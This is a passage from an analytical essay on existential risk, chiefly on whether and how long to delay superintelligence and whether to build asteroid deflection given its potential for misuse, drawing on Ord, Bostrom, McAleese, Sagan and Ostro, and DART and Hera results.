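Only human-caused risks could be large enough to make the delay a mistake, because natural risks are far below the break-even rate of 0.22% a year. Ord's estimate for natural hazards other than disease comes to about 0.0001% a year, which is some 2,200 times smaller. Even a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, which the survival record almost rules out, is only about a thirtieth of the break-even rate.

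*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Ord's estimates to compare these risks with the risk from AI. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all natural risks together add about 0.003% a year. That is still about seventy times too small to outweigh the benefit of the delay in the example, so human-caused state risks would outweigh it only if Ord has greatly underestimated them.

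New technologies other than AI are a bigger concern. McAleese combined Ord's figures for engineered pandemics, unforeseen dangers and other human-caused dangers, and got a risk of about 8% this century. Spreading this evenly over the century and adding the state risks gives about 0.09% a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it cuts it only to 9.5%. But nobody knows when these technologies will arrive, and a decade in which several arrived could be far more dangerous than average.

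McAleese guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this chance by one percentage point. On these guesses, a year's delay would reduce the AI risk about 300 times as much as it would increase the state risks. McAleese thought humanity could safely wait a thousand years if the state risks were the only other risks. But other technologies also add risk, so McAleese recommended against a delay of even a few centuries.

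A reviewer doubted that research would lower the risk at a steady rate, since reducing it from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%. McAleese replied that diminishing returns might be offset as the number of researchers grew and their work became more relevant with superintelligence approaching, but later added a curve with diminishing returns to the analysis.

Diminishing returns can justify a longer wait. If research removes 2% of the remaining AI risk each year, the risk also falls by one point a year at first, but it is still 18% after fifty years, when the steady rate would have brought it to zero. With other risks at 0.09% a year, another year of research would be worth the wait until the AI risk had fallen to about 4.4%, which would take some 120 years. The other risks can't be assumed to stay constant for that long.

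Kenzi Amodei, whose views appear in *Superintelligence 27*, reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, suspects that the dangers before AI are larger than Bostrom thinks. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but see no sign of a civilisation that has spread among them. So some step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation, known as the Great Filter, must be extremely hard to get past. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, it probably isn't the creation of a hostile superintelligence, because a superintelligence would itself spread visibly through space. That leaves other dangers, most likely ones that come before AI.

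If she is right, waiting could be very dangerous. But the hard step may be one we have already passed, such as the origin of life. One member of the reading group replied that the known risks, even added together, don't look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation. Another pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without leaving their planet. The lack of any sign of other civilisations is therefore a reason to be less sure that the other risks are small, but it doesn't give us a figure to compare with 0.22% a year.

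### When extra years bring no extra safety

The break-even calculation assumes that people use the delay to make the transition safer. In a case Bostrom describes, everything in the world slows down by the same amount, including safety research, so events happen in the same order and the transition is no safer. A delay helps only if it slows the dangerous technology more than it slows the work of making it safe.

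The philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that anyone can separate the two. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he accepts that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent machine, but he distinguishes two kinds of unsolved problem. Engineers don't yet know how to make the batteries of ten years from now, but they know what sort of work will produce them, whereas nobody has any idea how to travel back in time and capture a live Tyrannosaurus. Agar puts the control of superintelligence in the first group and expects the solution to come from progress in AI itself, so delaying AI would also delay the solution.

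Agar also expects machines to gain the ability to act in the world only gradually. Watson, the IBM system that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name a city in New Zealand but could not plan a trip there. Agar thinks this slow growth will protect people from hostile machines.

If Agar were completely right, the risk after a ten-year delay would still be 10%, so even the tiny risk from asteroids would make the delay a small net loss. But his argument doesn't count equally against every delay. If safety researchers need advanced systems to study, a pause would be most useful after those systems exist and before anyone gives them power over anything important.

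The need for preparation is even a reason to start early on a dangerous technology, according to an argument that Bostrom traces to the engineer Eric Drexler. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's arguments from a German university, gives the AI version, in which society won't prepare seriously until a large research effort is under way, and an effort that begins earlier takes longer because it has less existing technology to build on.

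Suppose an effort that starts today takes 40 years, and one that starts in 20 years takes 25. The early start brings the technology five years sooner but gives people 40 years of serious preparation instead of 25. Bostrom presents this argument for starting early without endorsing it. It fails if people would prepare without a large research effort, or would fail to prepare even after one began.

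### Which technology should come first

The discussion so far has assumed that the dates of the other dangers are fixed. If people can influence when dangerous technologies arrive, they may also be able to choose the order. Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects with atomic precision. A friendly superintelligence could protect people from weapons made with nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safer. Humanity would therefore have to survive both risks if nanotechnology came first, but perhaps only the risk from superintelligence if that came first.

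We can roughly quantify this with the estimates McAleese used, a 10% risk from AI and an 8% risk from the other new technologies. If AI comes first and then removes all the other risks, humanity has a 90% chance of survival. If the others come first, the chance is 0.92 × 0.90, or about 83%. The order matters here, unlike in the earlier example of two dangers in sequence, because surviving AI protects people from the other risks.

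In 2003 Bostrom concluded that people should create superintelligence with great care and "as soon as possible". By 2014 he had weakened this view. He considered natural risks small, so he thought the exact date might matter little as long as superintelligence came before the other dangerous technologies. He also saw strong reasons to expect that creating it would become less dangerous over several decades, as researchers made progress on controlling it and perhaps as countries learned to cooperate. This would favour a later date, especially if AI was much more dangerous than the other technologies.

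The main objection to the preferred order, which McAleese raises, is that bringing AI forward leaves less time to make it safe. AI is also the largest single risk on Ord's list, so humanity would face its worst danger first and with the least preparation. How much this matters depends on the size of the AI risk.

If developing AI first would carry a 10% risk, developing the other technologies first would be equally good only if AI's risk fell to about 2.2% in the meantime. If developing AI first would carry a 50% risk, a fall to about 46% would be enough, which would take a little over four years at McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year. The case for putting AI first is therefore weakest when AI is most dangerous, because each year of preparation then removes more risk and fewer people would survive to benefit from AI's protection.

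The calculation also assumes that a friendly superintelligence would remove every other risk. McAleese's reviewer saw no reason to assume this, and David Bernard's report lists the many premises it depends on. If the superintelligence removed only half of the 8% risk from other sources, creating it first would give an 86.4% chance of survival. Facing the other risks first would then give the same chance if the AI risk fell from 10% to 6.1% in the meantime.

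### Whether anyone can choose the order

Bostrom's more general advice is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. McAleese prefers this to speeding up AI, because slowing the other technologies would also make AI arrive before them, without reducing the time for safety research. The call to halt research towards mirror bacteria is an attempt to slow one dangerous technology.

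Bostrom argues that even if continued research will eventually produce every important technology, it still matters when people develop each one, who does so and in what circumstances. Governments can affect all three by giving or withholding money. He is replying to scientists' common objection that stopping research is futile because somebody somewhere will do it anyway.

Slowing a technology is harder when many groups could develop it. McAleese points out that if each group judges the danger for itself, the most optimistic one can go ahead while the others hold back. If twenty groups could each build a dangerous technology, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly deciding it was safe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one built it. An agreement to slow a technology therefore has to cover almost every group that could develop it.

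Waiting can also increase the number of organisations able to afford to build a superintelligence, because computers get cheaper. Some of these organisations won't have the money for a safety team. McAleese suggests slowing progress in computer hardware too, but admits that chip makers have strong reasons to resist.

Work on one technology can lead to another, so people who try to develop technologies in the safest order could end up with the most dangerous one. Bostrom considers a plan to copy human brains into software before anyone builds superintelligence by other means, in the hope that the copies would keep human values. The research might instead teach engineers to build AI that imitates only parts of the brain, which he thinks could be more dangerous than AI designed from scratch. Even if the plan worked, humanity would later have to get through a second transition, from copied brains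 to more powerful AI.

### Counting only the people alive now

Bostrom returned to the question of timing in his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He cautions in an introductory note that other factors matter for deciding which date would be best overall. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient immediately, but without one the patient will almost certainly die of the disease. Waiting may allow a safer operation, but the patient could die first.

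The first model compares creating superintelligence immediately with never creating it. People now have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone's chance of dying each year as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they would have an average of 1,400 years left. Creating it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

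The second model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. During the wait, ordinary deaths act like a large state risk. With 40 years left on average, a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than ten times the 0.22% that would cancel the benefit of the delay in the earlier example.

The next table shows how much this changes the best delay if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. The middle column gives the working paper's results for people now alive. The last column applies the break-even rule, counting only other existential risks, at 0.09% a year.

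| AI risk if launched today | Best delay for people now alive | Best delay if only existential risk matters |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 43 years |

People in the middle column stop waiting once the risk falls to about 19%, while those in the last column wait until it is about 0.9%. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could disagree by decades about when to create it because only one of them gives special weight to people who would die during the wait.

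Slower safety research can lengthen the best delay or eliminate it. In the model, if the risk starts at 50%, the best delay for people now alive is about four years when research halves the risk each year and 9.4 years when it cuts the risk by a tenth each year. When research cuts the risk by only a hundredth each year, launching at once is best for them, because people would die faster than the technology became safer.

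That last result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the recommendation changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years, because the centuries of life they might gain count for much less. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the recommendation changes back to launching at once.

Other ways of living longer would also change the answer. *Superintelligence 27* points out that people who care only about those now alive should be much more careful about existential risk once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life through specific technologies. If ordinary medicine could give people 700 years, the highest acceptable risk in the first model would drop from 97% to 50%, because they would have much more to lose.

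Under many of the working paper's assumptions, the best course is to move quickly until the technology exists, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. This would partly answer Agar's objection, because researchers could study the finished system during the pause. But according to the paper, a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### A proposal to gain ten years

In July 2026, the non-profit research group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for a much longer delay. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a slowdown that each side can verify, with companies in several countries advancing gradually instead of racing in secret. Companies would have to share everything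 except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the plan with five others, told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems of superintelligence. On Ord's estimates, the other existential risks would add about 0.9% over the ten years. If superintelligence would carry a 10% risk in 2030, the delay would have to cut that risk by only about 0.8 percentage points to break even. Judged by what is good for people now alive, a delay of about ten years would be right if the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, but far too long if it started at 20%.

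The plan's opponents put more weight on what people would lose by waiting. Semafor reports criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. According to Bostrom's working paper, 170,000 people die each day, which comes to about 620 million over ten years. Superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths if it went well. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group is "not exactly de-growthers", but thinks people have to avoid the risks to get the benefits.

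The delay would also need rivals to cooperate. Axios lists a deadlocked Congress, an American administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China among the obstacles. If only the most careful companies slowed down, others could take the lead and create superintelligence almost as soon, with less attention to safety. Kokotajlo thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen.

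## When removing one risk changes another

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that removing one danger leaves the others unchanged. Asteroid defence may be an exception, because anyone able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to deflect one towards it. Carl Sagan illustrated the problem with the story of Camarina, an ancient Greek city in Sicily. As Skeptic magazine retells it, the citizens drained a marsh to improve public health, and their enemies wiped them out once the marsh no longer protected them.

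### The deflection dilemma

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, Sagan and Ostro (1994) put the chance of a globally catastrophic impact in the twenty-first century at about 1 in 5,000. They supported a search for asteroids but opposed building anything to deflect them until astronomers found one heading for Earth. The search would probably give decades of warning, so humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting. Later technology would also be cheaper and safer.

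Building an asteroid defence early would create a new danger, because the same technology could be used to aim a harmless asteroid at Earth. This is harder than turning a dangerous asteroid away, but some researchers thought the difference in effort was less than "orders of magnitude". They and their colleagues calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons, slightly more than the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit Earth in 2070.

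Astronomers knew of about 100 asteroids a kilometre across in 1994, and roughly one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. Sagan and Ostro expected a full survey to find 2,000, which would mean one every five years. They included a new Hitler, a religious fanatic and a careless technician among the people who might divert one. Astronomers now think there are only about 920 asteroids of this size, so one would pass close enough every eleven years.

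Sagan and Ostro did not estimate the chance of misuse, but thought it was probably much higher than the chance of a natural impact. If a defence would stop every natural impact and a deliberate impact would be equally bad, the defence does more harm than good when the chance of misuse is above 1 in 5,000 per century, or 1 in 500,000 a year. Asteroid surveys have since cut the estimated natural risk to about 1 in 120,000 for the coming century, which lowers the break-even point to 1 in 12 million a year and strengthens the case against building a defence early.

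Comets are an exception to the argument for waiting. Sagan and Ostro thought they might make up a quarter of the serious impact hazard, and those from the outer solar system arrive with only a few months' warning. Deflecting an object with one month's warning means changing its speed by about 2.4 metres per second, but a single push of more than about 1 metre per second would break it up. Nobody could start building a defence that late. But Sagan and Ostro considered an adequate defence against comets unaffordable, and thought its risks were even less acceptable than its cost.

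Ostro and Sagan later suggested that the dilemma might explain why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. According to *Why making asteroid deflection tech might be bad*, an EA Forum post, they proposed that civilisations without asteroid deflection are eventually destroyed by a natural impact, while those with it are destroyed by its misuse or an accident. This explanation requires almost every civilisation to fail in one of these two ways, and there are many other possible explanations for the lack of signs.

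### Would anyone use an asteroid as a weapon?

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that Sagan overstated the danger. An asteroid weapon would be slow, hard to hide and usable only once. Even at 240,000 miles per hour, an asteroid would take over 24 days to travel the average distance from Mars to Earth, and defenders could use the same technology to push it away. A large impact would also harm the attacker's own country. A government that already has nuclear weapons would gain little from such a weapon, and a cult that wanted to kill everyone would find a contagious disease much cheaper.

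Founders Pledge admits that armed forces sometimes build weapons with little military use, as the Soviet Union did with some of its biological weapons. The danger might also grow if people settle space. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that a colony on Mars would have easier access to asteroids than Earth does, and could bombard Earth with them without ruining its own climate. Founders Pledge replies that a civilisation able to do this would probably have better weapons.

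These arguments are convincing about states that want to win wars, and fairly convincing about cults. They barely apply to accidents, such as one that happens while a company is moving an asteroid to mine it. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely but says it may still be a bigger risk than a natural impact.

The other main reply is that missing Earth is easier than hitting it. Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits* suggests that skilled attackers could aim at particular cities or farming regions, but a defender can succeed by pushing the asteroid almost anywhere else. *On the sensitivity of Apophis' 2029 Earth approach to small asteroid impacts* (2024) illustrates this by calculating what would happen if a small natural object struck the asteroid Apophis before it passes close to Earth in 2029. A change in speed of 5 centimetres per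 second could make Apophis hit Earth that year, but only at a very specific time and in a very specific direction. About 5% of changes between 10 centimetres and 1 metre per second would cause an impact.

The 5% is not an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker would choose the direction of the push. The smallest push that could make Apophis hit Earth is about the same size as the push needed to prevent a direct hit with several years' warning. This supports Sagan and Ostro's claim that causing an impact and preventing one need similar power, and Founders Pledge's claim that causing one needs much better aim.

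A failed deflection could also cause a later impact. If an asteroid passes through one of the small regions near Earth called keyholes, Earth's gravity bends its orbit so that it returns and hits years later. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) considers a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that slowly pulls an asteroid by flying beside it. If the tractor failed halfway, it could leave the asteroid on course for a keyhole. The paper discusses moving a threatening asteroid to a safer path, but also abandoning a mission if the asteroid's orbit remains too uncertain. Keyholes are narrow, so such an impact is unlikely, but it could happen without anyone intending harm.

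### What the deflection tests have added

NASA ran the first full-scale deflection test in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. NASA would have counted a 73-second change in Dimorphos's orbital period as a success, according to 24tv.ua's *В 2022 году человечество протаранило астероид*, a Russian-language news report. The collision shortened the period by about 33 minutes. *Hera probe gets 1st good look at asteroid system* (2026) reports that it slowed Dimorphos by only 2.7 millimetres per second. The minimum velocity change in the Apophis study is nearly twenty times as large, and Apophis is a bigger asteroid.

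According to *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025), the two asteroids posed no hazard to Earth before the test, and the test did not make a collision more likely. The impact threw boulders into their own orbits around the Sun, but *High-Speed Boulders and the Debris Field in DART Ejecta* (2025) finds that the impact alone will not bring any of the observed ones near Earth. The impact changed their closest distance to the Sun by at most 0.02%. Researchers have yet to work out whether other forces could bring some of them near Earth over long periods.

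A European spacecraft, Hera, reached the asteroids in November 2026. It found that the collision had left a crater as wide as Dimorphos itself, which surprised the researchers, and that the asteroid now tumbles chaotically, 24tv.ua reports. Computer models from 2024 had allowed for no distinct crater. Hera will spend six months studying the pair, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater*, and its measurement of Dimorphos's mass should help predict how other asteroids would respond to an impact. For now, the uncertainty is worse for an attacker than a defender, because a push twice as strong as planned would still make most asteroids miss Earth but could ruin an attempt to make one hit.

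DART also showed that deflection does not always need nuclear explosives. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, argues that if other methods are available, nuclear explosives may be needed only for the largest and most imminent asteroids. A nuclear programme might prevent such an impact, but it might also make war more likely and give governments a reason to keep their weapons. In 2005, Congress ordered a NASA study of ways to divert asteroids. Scientific American describes that study as a counterargument to proposals for a world without nuclear weapons.

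A small increase in the risk of nuclear war would cancel the benefit of deflecting asteroids with nuclear weapons. Ord estimates the existential risk from nuclear war this century at 1 in 1,000. Even if a nuclear programme removed the entire 1 in 120,000 risk of an impact by an asteroid over a kilometre across, and every such impact would otherwise have been an existential catastrophe, a relative increase of less than 1% in the risk from nuclear war would outweigh the benefit. In a summary for his institute, GCRI, Baum judges that nuclear deflection would probably increase risk overall, though with low confidence. Nobody knows whether nuclear weapons make the world safer by deterring wars or more dangerous by making them worse.

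The same caution applies to other natural hazards. Wiblin mentioned a proposal to stop a supervolcano from erupting by building a mountain on top of it, which might instead make the eruption worse. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was unsure anyone should accept the chance of increasing a risk that is already so low.

### Survivors who face natural hazards

An early catastrophe could also leave people less able to deal with a natural hazard they would otherwise have survived. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the example of a world recovering from nuclear war that can't spare the resources to divert an asteroid. They also point out that when the asteroid struck at the end of the age of the dinosaurs, enormous lava flows had already put the environment under stress.

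Such combinations are unlikely when both disasters are brief. Suppose nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century and would cause a ten-year famine. The chance of an eruption of 1,000 cubic kilometres during those ten years is about 1 in 1,700, so the chance of both is about 1 in 17,000. The lava flows in the age of the dinosaurs lasted for hundreds of thousands of years, which made an overlap with an impact far more likely.

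A slow recovery would be more dangerous than a short famine. If civilisation needed a thousand years to rebuild, there would be an almost 6% chance of such an eruption during the recovery and about a 1 in 500 chance of an impact by an asteroid over a kilometre across. The survivors might have lost the surveys people now use to identify which asteroids are safe.

The record of human survival limits how much this can add to extinction risk, because people survived for 200,000 years without telescopes, food reserves or any way of diverting asteroids. If the natural extinction risk were 0.12% per century, humans would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long. Even at that rate, the extinction risk over a thousand-year recovery is 1.2%. If the war has a 10% chance of happening this century, the danger adds 0.12 percentage points to the century's existential risk, about as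 much as Ord's whole estimate for nuclear war. Ord's figure for natural hazards would add only about 0.01 points.

The survivors could be worse off than prehistoric people, with smaller numbers, a damaged climate and no experience of living without machines. Baum's doubts about applying the record to modern society are strongest for the years just after a collapse. But the combined risk strengthens the case for preventing nuclear war before working on asteroids. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins conclude that a civilisation that avoids lesser catastrophes will be much better placed to handle later extinction threats.

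### Risk factors

Ord calls something a risk factor if it raises other existential risks, whether or not it could cause an existential catastrophe itself. He measures a risk factor by how much total existential risk over the next century would fall if it disappeared. His main example is war between great powers, including the threat of war. He told Wiblin and colleagues that removing it would eliminate about a tenth of total risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts total risk at one in six, so the reduction would be about 1.7 percentage points. That is about half his estimate for engineered pandemics and over 150 times his estimate for natural hazards other than disease.

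A risk factor can contribute to several dangers at different times, so it has no single place in a sequence of them. Tension between great powers could start a nuclear war this year, prompt secret work on biological weapons over the next decade, and later lead rival governments to build powerful AI before anyone knows how to control it. Better relations would reduce the risk of nuclear war, which accumulates each year, and would also make the arrival of powerful AI safer.

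Ord guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of existential risk as a risk factor, at least as much as he estimates it contributes directly. Most of this indirect contribution comes from the strain climate change puts on governments and the attention it takes away from other problems. He suggested that the strain might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. On his estimates for those two risks, removing the strain would reduce them by about 1.2 percentage points in total, slightly more than the top of his range.

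He is more sceptical of "double catastrophes", in which two rare disasters happen together. If each has an independent 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. Suppose extreme climate change has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would make extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Using Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, this adds only about 1 in 22,000 to the risk of extinction. A risk factor therefore matters most when it is likely and makes a large risk worse.

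### The case against ranking single hazards

Several critics think listing hazards is misleading. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas classify existential dangers by vulnerability and exposure as well as by the hazard itself. Vulnerability is how badly a shock would harm a society, and exposure is how much of the society it would reach. An eruption that darkened the sky would do far more damage if the world had little stored food and no way to move it.

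In a 2022 article, Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change, including the ways it could make other threats worse. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, a later paper that Arnscheidt led and Kemp contributed to argues that early work on global catastrophes concentrated on hazards and neglected how the global system amplifies them. Karin Kuhlemann similarly argues that slow, cumulative damage gets too little attention because people become used to it.

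A small example shows how a list of hazards can mislead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments and trade break down this century. This can't kill everyone, but it would raise the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic from 1% to 10%. The total risk is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

In a list of direct causes, all 2.8 points come under the pandemic and none under the breakdown. Yet preventing the breakdown would lower the total risk to 1%, a reduction of 1.8 points. If people could not prevent the breakdown but could prepare well enough that it raised the pandemic risk only to 5%, the total would fall by one point. The order also matters, because a breakdown after the pandemic would not affect the pandemic risk.

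Ord's way of measuring risk factors partly answers this criticism, because it gives the breakdown its 1.8 points. The pandemic still gets 2.8, since preventing it would remove the whole risk. These figures add up to more than the total because preventing either event would avert some of the same catastrophes. People can therefore rank risk factors and direct risks together, as long as they don't treat the figures as shares of one total.

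Donors and governments need some ranking of risks to decide where the next million dollars should go. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, an extra unit of work on a risk is worth the risk's probability *p* divided by the total work *x* on it. The best division makes *p*/*x* equal for every risk, so each risk should receive work in proportion to its probability. Ord adopts this rule in *The Precipice* for cases where risks are equally easy to reduce or nobody knows which is easier. The comparison is still necessary when risks interact, although interactions change the probabilities and a project that affects several risks should get credit for all of them.

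The disagreement is about how large the interactions are. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change far more dangerous than he does, largely because of its indirect effects. He had trouble reaching a large estimate of the risk from those effects, but said that few people had tried and that he was open to better examples. Wiblin suspected that stories in which several things go wrong seem likelier than they are because they are vivid. Ord agreed that this was possible, but warned that anyone in an argument can find a bias to accuse the other side of. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins agree with the critics that combined stresses are important, but still call human extinction "a very high bar" even for several threats together.

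The critics' case is strongest when people rank hazards by date, because a society's vulnerability has no arrival date and reducing it helps whichever shock comes first.

### Broad and targeted measures

Some work protects against several dangers, whatever order they come in. Nuclear war, supervolcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts could all fill the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. The researcher David Denkenberger studies how to feed people through such a period. A method that worked would help in a nuclear winter ten years from now or a volcanic winter ten thousand years from now, if people kept it ready.

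Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads, and ensuring that some people survive it. If each layer has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the risk of extinction is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, and halving any one layer's chance of failure halves that risk. Prevention usually has to be designed for a particular danger, while one store of food can help people survive several.

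The next table compares broad and targeted measures using Ord's estimates for this century. The effects are invented for illustration.

| Measure | Existential risk removed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Halve the risk due to war between great powers | 0.83 |
| Lower every existential risk by 1% | 0.17 |
| Lower the risk from engineered pandemics by 5% | 0.17 |
| Lower the risk from AI by 1% | 0.1 |
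| Halve the risk from nuclear war and supervolcanoes with emergency food | 0.055 |
| Remove all natural risks other than disease | 0.01 |

A measure that lowered every risk by 1% would do about seventeen times as much good as removing every natural hazard other than disease, but such a measure may be very hard to find. Emergency food doesn't reduce the risk from AI, so it ranks below a 1% reduction in that risk alone.

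Ord worries that thinking about risk factors could lead people to spread their work too widely. Better education might well make humanity safer, but millions of people already work on it, and someone who wanted to work on education anyway could easily decide it was the best way to prevent extinction. By the *p*/*x* rule, an extra person should choose peace between great powers over engineered pandemics only if peace receives less than half as much relevant work. That seems unlikely if all diplomacy counts as relevant work, though a few neglected problems, such as keeping communication open during a crisis, might qualify.

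Baum (2021), in *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, sees an acute shortage of analysis that covers several risks at once, though he also wants work on individual risks to continue. Founders Pledge prefers broad measures because nobody can predict which weapons future states will build. It recommends strengthening arms control in general and improving the rules for the use of space over campaigning against asteroid weapons. This argument applies best to distant dangers that people can't yet identify, and is weaker for known dangers such as engineered pandemics, where a targeted measure can be ready in time.

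Broad measures can also create new dangers. Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp, like Bostrom, have warned that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive attacks or authoritarian rule. One trade-off GCRI lists is that a world government could reduce many risks through cooperation but make a repressive worldwide regime more likely. On Ord's estimates, a world government that lowered all other existential risks by a tenth would remove about 1.7 percentage points of risk. Total risk would still rise if the world government increased the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than that.
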